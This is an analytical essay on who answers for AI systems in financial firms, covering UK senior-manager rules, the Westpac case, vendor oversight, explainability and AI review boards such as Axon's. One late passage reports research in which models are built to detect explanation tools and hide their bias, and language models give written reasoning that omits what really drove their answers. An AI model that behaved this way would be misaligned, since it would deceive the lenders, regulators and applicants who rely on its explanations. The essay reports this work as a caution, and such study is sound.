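Several respondents to DP5/22 recommended the approach of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which issued principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. Under these principles, an appropriate authority within the firm approves the use of AI in decisions, and the firm is accountable for the models it buys as well as those it builds. In November 2025, MAS proposed fuller guidelines that would make boards and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. Under both the principles and the proposed guidelines, the firm chooses which individual answers for an AI system.

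Hong Kong gives securities firms a somewhat clearer starting point. Each core function needs a manager in charge, and these functions include risk management, compliance, information technology and the key business lines, so a firm has to fit AI into one or more of them. The securities regulator's November 2024 circular on generative AI also makes senior management responsible for overseeing a language model throughout its life.

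Australia's Financial Accountability Regime (FAR) makes executives responsible for particular subjects, including information technology and the prevention of money laundering. When two executives hold the same responsibility, they are jointly accountable for it, so neither can excuse a failure by saying it was the other's job. Joint accountability does not help when the executives hold different responsibilities and the failure falls between them.

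All three jurisdictions thus face much the same choice as the UK. Buckley and colleagues illustrate the danger with an Australian case.

### Who would have answered at Westpac

Westpac admitted that it had failed to report more than 19.5 million international transfer instructions on time, according to the Federal Court of Australia. Most of these came through arrangements with foreign banks. KYC360's *What Westpac's woes tell us about AML compliance* attributes only 2,314 unreported transfers to LitePay, Westpac's cheap remittance product. Buckley and colleagues blame faulty software that the bank wrote for remittances for its 23 million breaches of financial crime law, but these figures suggest a more complicated cause.

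The reporting failure came from badly implemented middleware, the software that passed data from payment systems to monitoring software, according to iTnews' *Westpac review asks if bank's IT stack is 'best practice'*. AUSTRAC, the Australian agency that enforces the money-laundering laws, also alleged that Westpac had known of a problem in detecting payments linked to child exploitation on the LitePay platform, according to iTnews' *Westpac busted 23m times over epic money tracking system failure*. There were therefore at least two failures in different parts of the bank, and a different manager would naturally have answered for each.

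| Option | Who would probably have answered | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI manager | Nobody | The middleware was ordinary software |
| Head of technology or operations | The executive in charge of payment systems | May not have known which transfers the law required the bank to report |
| Head of risk or compliance | The executive in charge of money-laundering controls | Relied on data from systems that others ran |
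| Business heads | One for services to foreign banks, another for LitePay | Each saw only part of the failure |
| Board | All the directors | Relied on reports from executives |

The dedicated AI manager is the worst choice, because the post covers only what counts as AI, and the damage came from something that didn't. For the unreported transfers, the compliance executive looks like the best choice. That person could have compared the number of transfers the bank received with the number of reports it filed, and a shortfall in the millions would have been visible without any knowledge of middleware. The choice is harder for LitePay, because someone had to design checks suited to the product's customers, and that task could have belonged to either the business head or the compliance executive.

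Westpac suspended bonuses for the executives who ran compliance while it worked out who was accountable, according to Finextra's *Westpac to rebuild financial crime tools and double compliance staff*. The bank stressed in its own report that it had found no intentional misconduct. It also promised clearer responsibilities for its financial crime staff and put a new general manager in charge of money-laundering reporting, according to JD Supra's *Internal Investigation Report Stresses Lack of Intentional Misconduct*. These changes suggest that responsibilities had been unclear before.

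Westpac's chief executive, Brian Hartzer, resigned within a week of AUSTRAC's court filing in November 2019. Regulators later cleared the senior managers. Niall Coburn complained in *Westpac executives escape AML liability* that nobody was accountable for the failures and that the outcome appeared to have watered down BEAR, Australia's regime at the time.

The complaint describes the result fairly, but the case is a poor test of the regime. Westpac had been missing reports since 2013, and BEAR did not take effect for large banks until July 2018. BEAR also focused on a bank's financial standing, which a large and profitable bank could keep while breaking reporting rules. FAR's added duty covers the money-laundering statute, so a similar failure today would expose the responsible executives to a much more direct case. Still, some of the LitePay failures continued until June 2019, almost a year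 into BEAR, so having named executives did not by itself bring the failures to light quickly.

### Suppliers outside the regulatory perimeter

Westpac at least controlled the staff who ran its systems. A bank that buys a credit model depends on a vendor that is usually outside the regulatory perimeter, meaning that its work does not need a financial regulator's authorisation. The FCA can fine the bank's head of lending but has no similar power over the vendor's chief engineer. The named manager then answers for work that the vendor did and may not want to explain.

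Respondents to DP5/22 said AI suppliers did not always give firms enough information to govern the products properly. They wanted evidence of responsible development, independent validation and continuing governance. Some doubted that every firm had the expertise to investigate a supplier's model even if it got the documents. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the Treasury Committee that only 34% of management in a joint survey with the FCA felt they fully understood the models they used. He thought understanding was a particular problem with third-party models.

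A manager can ask for much of the missing information in the contract. For the phone-based model, useful terms would include:

- a description of the data and tests behind the model, and the groups of people on whom it performs badly;
- notice before the vendor changes the model, with time to test the new version;
- prompt reports of faults, including those that other customers find;
- the names of important subcontractors and the right to object to new ones;
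- access for the bank's auditors and regulators; and
- help with moving to another supplier, including the return of the bank's data.

UK regulators already expect contracts for important outsourced services to include access and audit rights. Notice of changes is especially important with AI. Mutton said that knowing when a model has changed is one of the hardest parts of controlling it, and a bank's past tests are little evidence of how an untested version will behave. The manager can also do some checks without the vendor's help. For example, the bank can check its own lending records for unusual patterns of refusals without seeing the model's code.

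However, contract terms depend on bargaining power. A large bank may get these terms from a small vendor, while a small lender buying from a global technology company will probably have to accept standard ones. Addleshaw Goddard's lawyers warn that detailed due diligence may be unrealistic when a tool is proprietary. A manager in that position can still refuse to buy the tool, or limit it to uses where mistakes do little harm. An indemnity from the vendor could cover some of the bank's losses, but the manager would still owe the same duty to the regulator. The manager also still has work to do after signing a good contract, as the PRA made clear when it fined Abarca over TSB's supplier.

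The UK's critical third parties regime, in force since January 2025, gives regulators some direct power over suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company if disruption to its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then jointly oversee those services. They can demand information, investigate, and make and enforce rules.

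The Treasury Committee had recommended that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The first four designations, of companies belonging to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, took effect on 13 July, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* reports that the EU had designated 19 technology providers under its own version of the regime.

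The Treasury chose these four as cloud and technology providers. Several of them also sell AI models, but none is mainly an AI developer. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that the Treasury Committee welcomed the designations and said the government might need to add specific AI firms as the financial sector uses them more. The law doesn't limit the number of designations, so the Treasury could add these firms without new legislation.

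Designating more providers would fill only part of the gap, because the regime addresses whether important services can withstand and recover from disruption. It could help a manager whose bank depends on a cloud provider that will not answer an individual customer's questions about outages. It would do little about a credit model that stays online and discriminates, and the small vendor behind such a model is unlikely to be important enough to designate. Designation also does not bring a provider's executives under the SMCR, and the Treasury says financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers.

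A small vendor could still become a shared weakness if many lenders bought its model. From 2027, firms will have to give the regulators more detail about the third parties they rely on, according to Linklaters. That should make such vendors easier to find, although a manager at any one lender would see only that lender's contract.

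## What steps a responsible manager must take

The legal test for a manager responsible for an AI system is whether they took reasonable steps, but no UK rule lists those steps for AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, regulators instead apply existing rules on consumer protection, model risk, operational resilience and outsourcing. The manager therefore has to work out which of those rules the system might break and how to prevent that. Under its enforcement guidance, the FCA will not judge managers with hindsight, and it considers the complexity of the business and what the manager knew or should have known.

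Buckley and colleagues want something more definite. They would add two duties, AI due diligence and explainability, to manager-responsibility regimes.

### Due diligence before purchase or deployment

The 2021 article calls for a "full stocktaking of all characteristics of the AI". Nobody could do this literally, since even the developers of a large machine-learning model do not know everything about how it behaves. The article also calls for a more practical step, which is to map the datasets a system uses and analyse their bias, gaps and quality.

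The data for the phone-based credit model might have a gap for people whom lenders turned away in the past, since there is no record of whether they would have repaid a loan. The data may also reflect the preferences of the loan officers who chose the borrowers. Its quality could suffer if some handsets record activity less often than others. If most past borrowers were in their twenties, the vendor's accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well the model works for pensioners, and the manager should know this before offering them loans.

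Such a map would show that the score depends on daily phone use, but it would not prove that the model discriminates. A careful reader could then ask which customers regularly leave their phones off for a day, a question that an overall accuracy figure from the vendor would not prompt.

### Explainability during use

Buckley and colleagues accept that people disagree about who should receive an explanation of a system and how much detail that person needs. They suggest that regulators set the standard according to the risk and the audience, and that supervisors check whether firms meet it. The main audiences have quite different needs.

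| Audience | What the explanation should let them do | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible manager | Decide whether to use, limit or stop the system | Purpose, inputs, known failures, and test results for different groups of customers |
| Technical staff | Find and correct faults | Model documentation and a history of versions |
| Regulator or court | Reconstruct what the firm knew and did | Dated tests, approvals and records of objections |
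| Customer | Correct an error or contest a decision | The main reasons for that decision, in plain language |

A firm can explain its model well enough for one audience but not for another. A chart of the model's 300 most influential inputs may help an engineer, but a rejected applicant cannot do much with it.

### Why the duties would be "non-waivable"

In their 2021 article, Buckley and colleagues call for a "non-waivable" standard of due diligence and explainability. They do not say who might waive it or argue separately for making it non-waivable, but the rest of the article supplies some reasons. Managers who accept AI developers' assurances too easily would probably also sign a contract that gave up their right to answers. A firm that could waive the duty would also be most tempted to do so for its most profitable systems. Buckley and colleagues compare AI with the complex securities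 that banks sold before the 2008 crisis. Senior managers struggled to understand the risks of those securities but had little incentive to stop, because the profits raised their pay and reputation.

But the same article also suggests that regulators could use a risk assessment to decide whether a system needs to be explainable. The two positions are consistent only if assessing and recording how much explanation a system needs is always required, while the amount can vary. That reading seems more workable, because a strict rule might force a bank to give up a fraud detector that works well but that nobody can explain in detail, which would hurt customers. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone makes a related point about insurers in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*. He says that different uses bring different risks, so each needs its own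 controls.

### Spiegelhalter's seven questions

As a checklist, Buckley and colleagues recommend seven questions that the statistician David Spiegelhalter published in 2020 for anyone thinking of buying or using an algorithm. In paraphrase, they are:

1. Does it still work well in places where nobody has tried it before?
2. Would a simpler method that is easier to see through and harder to break do just as well?
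3. Could the user tell any interested person how it generally works?
4. Could the user tell someone how it reached the result in their own case?
5. Can it recognise when it is on uncertain ground, and admit it?
6. Do the people using it trust it by about the right amount?
7. Does it bring a real benefit in practice?

The second question is easy to overlook and can save the most work. If a traditional scorecard with a dozen inputs predicts repayment about as well as the phone-based model, the manager can use the scorecard and avoid most of the trouble of explaining the more complex model. A vendor has no reason to offer this comparison, so the manager has to ask for it.

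None of the seven questions is directly about bias or what happens when the supplier changes the product. A lender could use average results to answer them all fairly well and still turn away people who keep a day of rest. The checklist works better alongside the data map than as a replacement for it.

### What the FCA expects

In January 2026 Sheldon Mills, who was leading the FCA's long-term review of AI in retail finance, asked what reasonable steps look like when a model updates weekly, includes components the firm does not control, or behaves differently as soon as new data arrive. He pointed out that the existing framework assumed that systems changed occasionally and behaved predictably, and that responsibility clearly lay within the firm (Mills, 2026, *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*). He left the question open and announced no new rules.

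In May the FCA invited feedback on what "good" looks like in the safe use of AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), which draws on the regulator's contact with firms, supervisory work and testing schemes. One of these schemes, AI Live Testing, lets firms try out systems in real conditions with the regulator's support and oversight (FOW, 2026).

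The examples cover consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a Latham & Watkins briefing in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). A media alert in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) summarises the FCA's findings on governance as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance", which O’Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026) links to firms' suppliers. For a manager who buys in a model, the obvious response is to run the firm's own tests instead of relying on the vendor's.

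Latham's lawyers expect closer supervision of AI. They advise firms to compare each AI use with the FCA's examples and to be ready to prove that they meet its expectations. A manager who follows good practice but keeps no record of it may therefore not be protected. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) had already predicted that enforcement over AI would rely on existing obligations, and named failures of governance and oversight as a likely ground.

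The FCA followed on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the regulator is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. Firms must work out which of these activities need authorisation. Some products may need it at launch, while others may need it later if changes bring them within regulation. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports that a company cannot avoid the requirement by calling itself a provider.

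This adds a step to due diligence that the 2021 article does not mention. A manager should check what the product is legally allowed to do, and check again when the supplier adds a feature. A software update that let a credit-scoring tool approach borrowers and arrange loans for them could take the tool across the regulatory perimeter. The FCA also wants firms to communicate openly about agents (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*) and to set clear limits on what agents can do (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

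David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. The consultancy Grant Thornton's *Mills Review* also warns that managers may struggle to produce evidence that they took reasonable steps.

Rundle's criticism seems largely right. A manager can learn from an example of good monitoring what to aim for, but not whether monthly checks would have been enough. The regulator then decides that after the harm, which is hard on careful managers and gives careless ones an excuse. Mills defends the FCA's approach on the grounds that detailed rules would leave less room to adapt as the technology changes. That is a good reason not to prescribe a particular bias test, but the FCA could still publish worked cases and state whether the manager in each had done enough.

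### A lender whose model changes every week

Suppose a lender buys the phone-based credit model, and the supplier updates it every Monday. The head of consumer lending answers for it. Before launch, that manager should have on file:

- a statement of which loans and customers the model will score, and which it will not;
- the data map, with a note of any input that could stand in for religion, disability or another protected characteristic;
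- tests on the lender's own past applicants, including a comparison with a simpler scorecard;
- the supplier's written account of what a weekly update can and cannot change;
- a plain summary of the model's functions, limits and risks that the manager can present without help;
- the results that would lead the lender to stop using the model, the names of the people who can stop it, and a tested fallback; and
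- the objections that staff raised, and the reasons for going ahead anyway.

A responsible manager needs a fallback for when the AI system is unavailable or has to be switched off. Buckley and colleagues want systems that learn to have an off switch, where the risk justifies one, and a contingency plan. CMS's *FCA Mills Review early indications for AI development in financial services* asks whether a firm could suspend an AI agent without disrupting its regulated services. A lender will be very reluctant to switch off its model if it has dismissed everyone who knew how to assess a loan by hand. RPC's *AI in financial services* recommends that firms test "severe but plausible" scenarios, and losing the model for a week would be a sensible one to include.

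After each update, the file should gain:

- the version number, the date and the supplier's description of the change;
- a comparison of the old and new versions on the same set of past applications;
- any result outside the limits the manager set, and who decided what to do about it; and
- the latest figures on live approvals, complaints and missed payments.

The comparison has to take place before the new version goes live, because live results come too slowly. Suppose 100 applicants a week leave their phones off for one day, and the lender normally approves 60 of them. An update cuts the approval rate to 55%. Weekly approvals in this group vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.9 (the square root of 100 × 0.6 × 0.4), so a drop of five is not unusual. Over four weeks, the lender would expect 240 approvals and get about 220, a gap of roughly two standard deviations, which is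 enough to justify an investigation. But by then the supplier has updated the model three more times. Missed payments take even longer to appear, so the lender may never learn how accurate any one version was.

Running both versions on the same past applications avoids much of this problem, because any difference in the decisions then comes from the update. The lender can also invent pairs of applicants who differ only in whether they use their phones on Saturdays, and see whether their scores differ. The lender can do this without knowing anyone's religion, which it probably does not record. For this testing, the lender needs a contract that gives it notice of each update and time to test it.

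The manager could set a limit instead of reading 52 test reports a year. For example, any update that reverses more than 2% of past decisions could need a senior person's approval before it goes live. The manager would then review those updates and a sample of the rest. The PRA's case against Carlos Abarca suggests this could go wrong if the manager relies on a supplier's email saying it expects the tests to pass. Somebody has to check afterwards whether they did.

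Now suppose a rejected applicant complains that the decision was unfair. The manager should be able to produce:

- the version of the model that scored the application, and the data it used;
- the reasons the lender gave, and a check of whether they were the real ones;
- the finding of a person with the authority to reverse the decision;
- a search for other applicants with the same problem, and what the lender did for them; and
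- an account of whether earlier tests should have caught it.

Under UK data protection law, people can contest a firm's significant, purely automated decisions and obtain human intervention. A lender normally has eight weeks to answer a complaint before the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The supplier may replace the model eight times in that period, and a lender that did not keep the version it used cannot reproduce the decision. Tamara Raoufi, a lawyer quoted in TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, advises firms to build in accountability and auditability from the start instead of adding them later, which may be impossible for old versions of a model.

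### Where the steps stop being reasonable

Suppose instead that a phone maker changes its software so that its handsets report activity less often, and tells nobody. The credit model starts to score the owners of those phones lower. The lender's monitoring detects the fall after two weeks, and the manager pauses the model and reviews the refusals. Customers suffered harm, but the manager probably took reasonable steps, because a sensible person in that job could not have foreseen the change. If the same fault had run for six months because nobody looked at refusals by type of phone, the manager probably would not have taken reasonable steps, because the phone data were in the data map and the check would have taken little effort.

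If a supplier refuses to reveal how its model works, the manager would do better to bargain for tests of the model's behaviour than for its full source code, since the code of a machine-learning model explains little about why it scores people as it does. If the supplier also refuses to allow tests before each update, the manager cannot check anything in time. A manager who still wants the model for lending decisions can then reasonably insist on a version that does not change.

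More frequent updates make the problem harder. If the supplier updates the model daily, the lender can automate its comparison and run it every night. But if the model learns continuously from each application, there is no finished version to test. The manager could still limit how far scores can move between reviews, much as the SEC relied on fixed limits when it approved Nasdaq's order type. Without such a limit, the lender has only tested versions of the model it no longer uses.

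A lender with twelve employees could not do all this. The FCA's rules on monitoring customer outcomes, which are not specific to AI, allow for a firm's size. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) reports that smaller firms can use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and address harm. A small lender might check refusals and complaints every month and run a short set of made-up applications after each update. But an unfair refusal hurts the applicant just as much when the lender is small, so a firm that cannot carry out even basic checks on a model should not use it for decisions of this kind.

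The hardest case is a serious risk that nobody could have checked by any practical means. Some would argue that the manager has a defence, since the law requires only reasonable steps. Others would argue that using a system whose serious risks nobody can check is itself unreasonable. Buckley and colleagues' non-waivable standard tends to support the second view. That view also seems better when the lender knew it could not check the risk, because it could have used a simpler model. It is too harsh when the lender had good reason to think its tests covered the risk. No UK tribunal has yet had to distinguish between these two situations for an AI system.

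### Whether the manager needs to understand the mechanism

All these checks concern what the model does, and almost none concern how it works inside. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA launches Mills Review on AI future* (2026) suggests that the lack of explainability in many AI models could conflict with what the SMCR requires of senior managers, and that this may have slowed firms' use of AI. Whether there is a conflict depends on what the manager must be able to explain.

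Buckley and colleagues' definition covers functions, limits and risks, all of which a manager could describe from good tests. The accompanying checklist of Spiegelhalter's questions is stricter, because two of them concern how the system works and how it reached a particular result.

There are good reasons to want the stricter version. Tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test, and knowing that a model relied on daily phone use suggested testing it on people who take a day off. Engineers can also correct a fault more easily when they know its cause. Finally, telling applicants that the model is 94% accurate will not satisfy those who ask for a reason.

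An explanation of an AI system's output may be convincing without describing what actually produced the output. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues tested two popular methods for explaining the decisions of models such as credit scorers. LIME and SHAP vary a model's inputs and estimate how much each one matters. The researchers built deliberately biased models that detected these artificial inputs and gave unbiased results for them. One such model used German credit data and discriminated by gender, yet the explanations often pointed to a harmless feature. A dishonest vendor could therefore hide bias from a lender that checked only the explanations, though the study does not show that explanations of ordinary credit models mislead people in this way by accident.

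Language models raise the same problem when they explain themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in example questions so that the right answer was always "A". The models then favoured "A" on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact rates matter less than the general warning. A lender that uses a chatbot to write refusal letters should not assume that the letters give the real reasons for the refusals.

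Some people argue that testing and monitoring can replace explanation, as the philosopher Alex John London did for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how. A manager could likewise rely on a credit model that has passed thorough tests, which would probably be safer than trusting an elegant explanation that nobody has checked.

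The comparison with a drug is weaker for a model that changes every week. A drug stays the same after its trial, so the evidence continues to apply, whereas each update to the model makes some of the old evidence less relevant. Testing can replace most of the explanation a manager needs, but only if it is repeated for every version, and it does not give the rejected applicant a reason.

The lender can partly solve this by testing the explanations. If a refusal letter cites a missed payment as the main reason, staff can remove that payment from the application and run the same version of the model again. If the score hardly moves, the payment was probably not the main reason, and the lender should not send the letter. The check is imperfect because inputs can act in combination, but it takes little effort and needs no access to the model's internal workings.

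A manager who followed this approach would need to know what data the model uses, how it treats different customers, where it fails and how the lender would notice a failure. They would not need to follow the calculation behind each score. This standard is demanding, but a head of lending without a technical background could meet it with competent staff. The manager would depend on those staff to design good tests and report bad results honestly.

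## What AI review committees are and what they can decide

A manager who relies on staff to test a model can't count on an impartial assessment if the same staff chose the supplier or want the project to succeed. An AI review committee can offer a second opinion from people with a wider range of expertise and, ideally, less to gain. Buckley and colleagues propose such committees as a third tool alongside due diligence and explainability. But they spend only one paragraph on how the committees would work, and the name could apply to at least four quite different bodies.

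### Four bodies with one name

| Body | Who appoints it | What it can usually do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal committee drawn from several departments | Management | Approve, reject or comment on individual systems | Members depend on the firm for their careers |
| Committee of the board of directors | The board | Set limits, question executives and order changes | Relies on what executives report |
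| Outside panel appointed by the firm | The firm, at least at first | Advise, or occasionally bind the firm by contract | The firm controls what the panel sees and can close it |
| Panel created by a regulator | The regulator, or a body named in law | Whatever the law allows | Knows little about the firm, and ties the regulator to its advice |

A firm can have more than one AI review committee. *SCOR* (2025), a proposed framework for responsible AI, gives the example of the software maker SAP, which has an internal AI ethics committee and an external advisory board.

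Board committees had paid little specific attention to AI by 2021. Buckley and colleagues cite research by Maria Lillà Montagnani and Maria Lucia Passador, which suggests that the technology committees on some boards deal mainly with strategy. A board could instead have its audit or risk committee oversee AI.

Some AI developers have also operated without a board risk committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 25% on the criterion of having one. Under the company's policy at the time, the chief executive and a named officer decided whether to deploy a model and told the board before deploying it. This is fairly close to oversight by a named manager with no committee.

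### Whether regulators or firms would create them

Buckley and colleagues write that financial regulators "should create" independent AI review committees. Read literally, this means that regulators would appoint the panels. But their three examples, Axon, Google and Facebook, all set up their own. Elsewhere they count review committees among their "internal governance tools", and Zetzsche and colleagues had earlier described them as enhancing a firm's three lines of defence. Buckley and colleagues probably meant, though they do not say so, that regulators should make firms set up committees.

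A bank that appoints its own panel can choose agreeable members and stop paying difficult ones. A panel appointed by a regulator would not face the same pressure to please the bank. It could also compare systems across banks, and might notice that several trading algorithms are likely to sell at the same moment.

However, a regulator's panel would bring back much of what Buckley and colleagues reject. Requiring it to examine every system before use would amount to licensing, and the panel would face the same difficulty with models that change after approval.

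It would also complicate enforcement. Suppose the regulator's panel recommended the phone-based credit model, and the model then turned away people who keep a day of rest. To penalise the head of consumer lending, the regulator would have to argue that this manager should have known better than the experts it had picked, which a tribunal might find hard to accept.

For most firms, it would be better if the regulator set minimum standards of independence and the firm appointed the members. Small lenders could share a panel, which would spread the cost and let members learn from several firms' mistakes, although the lenders would need to trust it with commercial secrets. A panel appointed by the regulator makes more sense for risks that arise between firms.

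### What review boards decide in practice

For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, governments, universities and nonprofits. They chose technical staff over executives to get people with practical experience. Eight interviewees, including everyone who worked in health or finance, said their organisation had a board that reviewed algorithms.

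Five of the eight boards, all in health or finance, could stop a system. The other three, in government, technology and health, had no power to decide. Of those five, one decided by majority vote, one required unanimity, one left the decision to its co-chairs, and the two in finance approved systems by consensus.

The finance boards consisted of model risk officers, who served as part of their job and called on data scientists when needed. They reviewed every model, mostly by exchanging documents, and examined riskier ones more closely. One finance interviewee said approval could be nearly instant for a low-risk model and take two weeks to a month for a complex one. One health interviewee described a process that could last more than a year.

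Both finance interviewees also reported that a single person was responsible for approving algorithms, so an organisation can have both a named decision-maker and a review board, at least on paper. Interviewees valued a single decision-maker for speed and clear responsibility, but worried about overwork, conflicts of interest, narrow knowledge and what happens when that person leaves. They thought a committee would ease many of these problems. Hadley and colleagues conclude that relying on a single decision-maker may not be appropriate for AI, but their finance cases are at least as consistent with combining a single decision-maker and a committee.

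The study offers much less evidence on whether the boards work. Almost none of the interviewees could define success. Some counted reviews, approvals or overdue findings, and one finance interviewee cited the lack of public failures. None gave a threshold for success, and a board that quickly approved everything could do well on several of these measures. The researchers found some interviewees at a conference on fairness and accountability, so the sample probably over-represents organisations that take the subject seriously.

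Later work has not filled this gap. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, reports that the literature describes AI governance committees as an effective practice, but this is better evidence of agreement among researchers than of committees preventing harm.

### Design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) goes through the choices a company faces in setting up a board and illustrates them with existing boards. It does not measure which designs reduce harm, so its conclusions are reasoned judgements. The paper is aimed at companies that develop advanced AI, but a lender considering the phone-based credit model faces most of the same choices.

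An AI review committee can advise directors, review individual releases, check how the firm manages risk, interpret its ethical principles or take reports from whistleblowers. A bank's risk and audit functions already do some of this. The lender's committee would probably be most useful for questions that no single department is trained to answer, such as whether a score based on phone use is fair to people who switch their phones off for religious reasons.

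An AI review committee has the most influence before the firm has spent much money on a system. If a lender updates its model every week and a review takes two weeks, the committee can't review each version. It would have to approve the lender's tests and limits for updates instead.

**Appointment, removal and funding.** Schuett and colleagues often favour having a special committee choose the first members, because a bad start can destroy a board. The board would be more independent if its members then chose their own successors. Schuett and colleagues would allow a member to be removed only for a serious reason and by a special majority, never because of how that member decided a case. Direct funding gives a company leverage over the board, so they prefer an indirect route, such as a trust that the company funds several years in advance.

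**Expertise.** Most boards need technical, legal and ethical knowledge. The lender would also want someone who knows how refusals affect applicants, which engineers and lawyers may not know. Most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues list have between 10 and 20 members. A small lender could not fill a board of that size but might manage with three people and the right to call in specialists.

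**Access.** Employees can find things out informally, while outsiders depend heavily on what the firm gives them. A company may withhold information, delay it or hide the important part in a long document. The papers TSB's directors received, for example, did not include the supplier's letter. The lender's committee should be able to ask for a test and speak to the people who ran it, as well as read what management sends.

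A contract can make an outside board's decisions binding on a company, although the worst legal consequence of ignoring them would be liability for breach. An internal board has almost no way to make its decisions legally binding. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a board with the final say on whether an AI company may use a new system internally, and a separate staff team to prepare the report.

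A committee's veto is compatible with a named manager's responsibility, because the manager can still refuse any system the committee approves. If the committee could order a launch, the manager would answer for a decision they could not prevent. The committee's approval can therefore be a condition of launch, but it should never be sufficient. However, if the committee blocks a good fraud detector and customers lose money, no named person answers for the loss.

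Publishing a committee's advice makes it harder for the firm to ignore, but it could expose trade secrets, and members may speak less freely if they expect an audience. One compromise is to keep the advice confidential until the product launches and then let members discuss it. But the public never learns about the proposals the committee stopped, and stopping them may be its most useful work.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a contract could let a company's directors override an ethics board's binding decision only if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board. If a committee is advisory and the manager refuses its advice, the manager could have to give written reasons, which would go to the board of directors and stay on file for the regulator.

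### Axon's board, from face recognition to the Taser drone

Axon makes Tasers and is the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States. It set up an ethics board in 2018 to advise on AI products, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019).

By then the board had 11 members, with backgrounds in computer science, law, policing and civil rights. Axon chose the first members, and existing members suggested and ratified later ones. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined, partly because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Members could receive up to $15,000 a year, made up of $5,000 plus another $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University, to help staff the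 board. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was a board member.

The board had good access to information. Members put detailed questions to engineers, and the board reported that Axon had never refused a request for information. Time was a bigger problem, because Axon's presentations took up much of the early meetings, and in one case members learned about a product shortly before they were due to discuss it. Axon responded by sending material in advance and planning meetings around product development.

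After about a year of work, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It was particularly concerned about uneven accuracy across races, ethnicities and genders. Axon agreed the same day to keep the technology off its products, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019). Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", Complex reported.

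Buckley and colleagues cite this success, and it was real, but it required fairly little of Axon. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, so it gave up only a possible future product, and only for the time being.

The board's members later also credited it with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. According to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*, the board also called for regulation of licence plate readers when Axon planned to enter that market.

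In May 2022 the board considered Axon's proposal for a small pilot of a drone armed with a Taser. Police would use the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need.

On 2 June, soon after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, with cameras and AI surveillance to activate them. The board had never evaluated this use, according to the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION*, and had warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance.

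Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they said they had pleaded with Axon to pull back, and that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them. They had always understood their role was advisory, and Axon had rejected their advice before.

Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reported that Axon then paused the drone. The public protest seems to have achieved what the vote did not, though a board can hardly use that tactic twice, and other criticism may have contributed to the pause.

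Later that year Axon formed the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council to comment on a limited number of products. In December 2025 the company began testing face recognition on body cameras with police in Edmonton, Canada. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes a limited trial of feasibility and functionality. According to the Associated Press, about 50 officers wore the cameras, which checked faces against watch lists of roughly 7,000 people. The officers saw no matches during the trial because staff analysed the results later.

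Smith said the technology had become significantly more accurate since 2019. Friedman wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and objected that the trial lacked transparency and accountability. Axon (2025) said it was proceeding "with insights from" its new council, wording that leaves unclear whether the council supported the trial. In October 2026 Axon (2026) announced a more powerful body camera and again described the council as independent.

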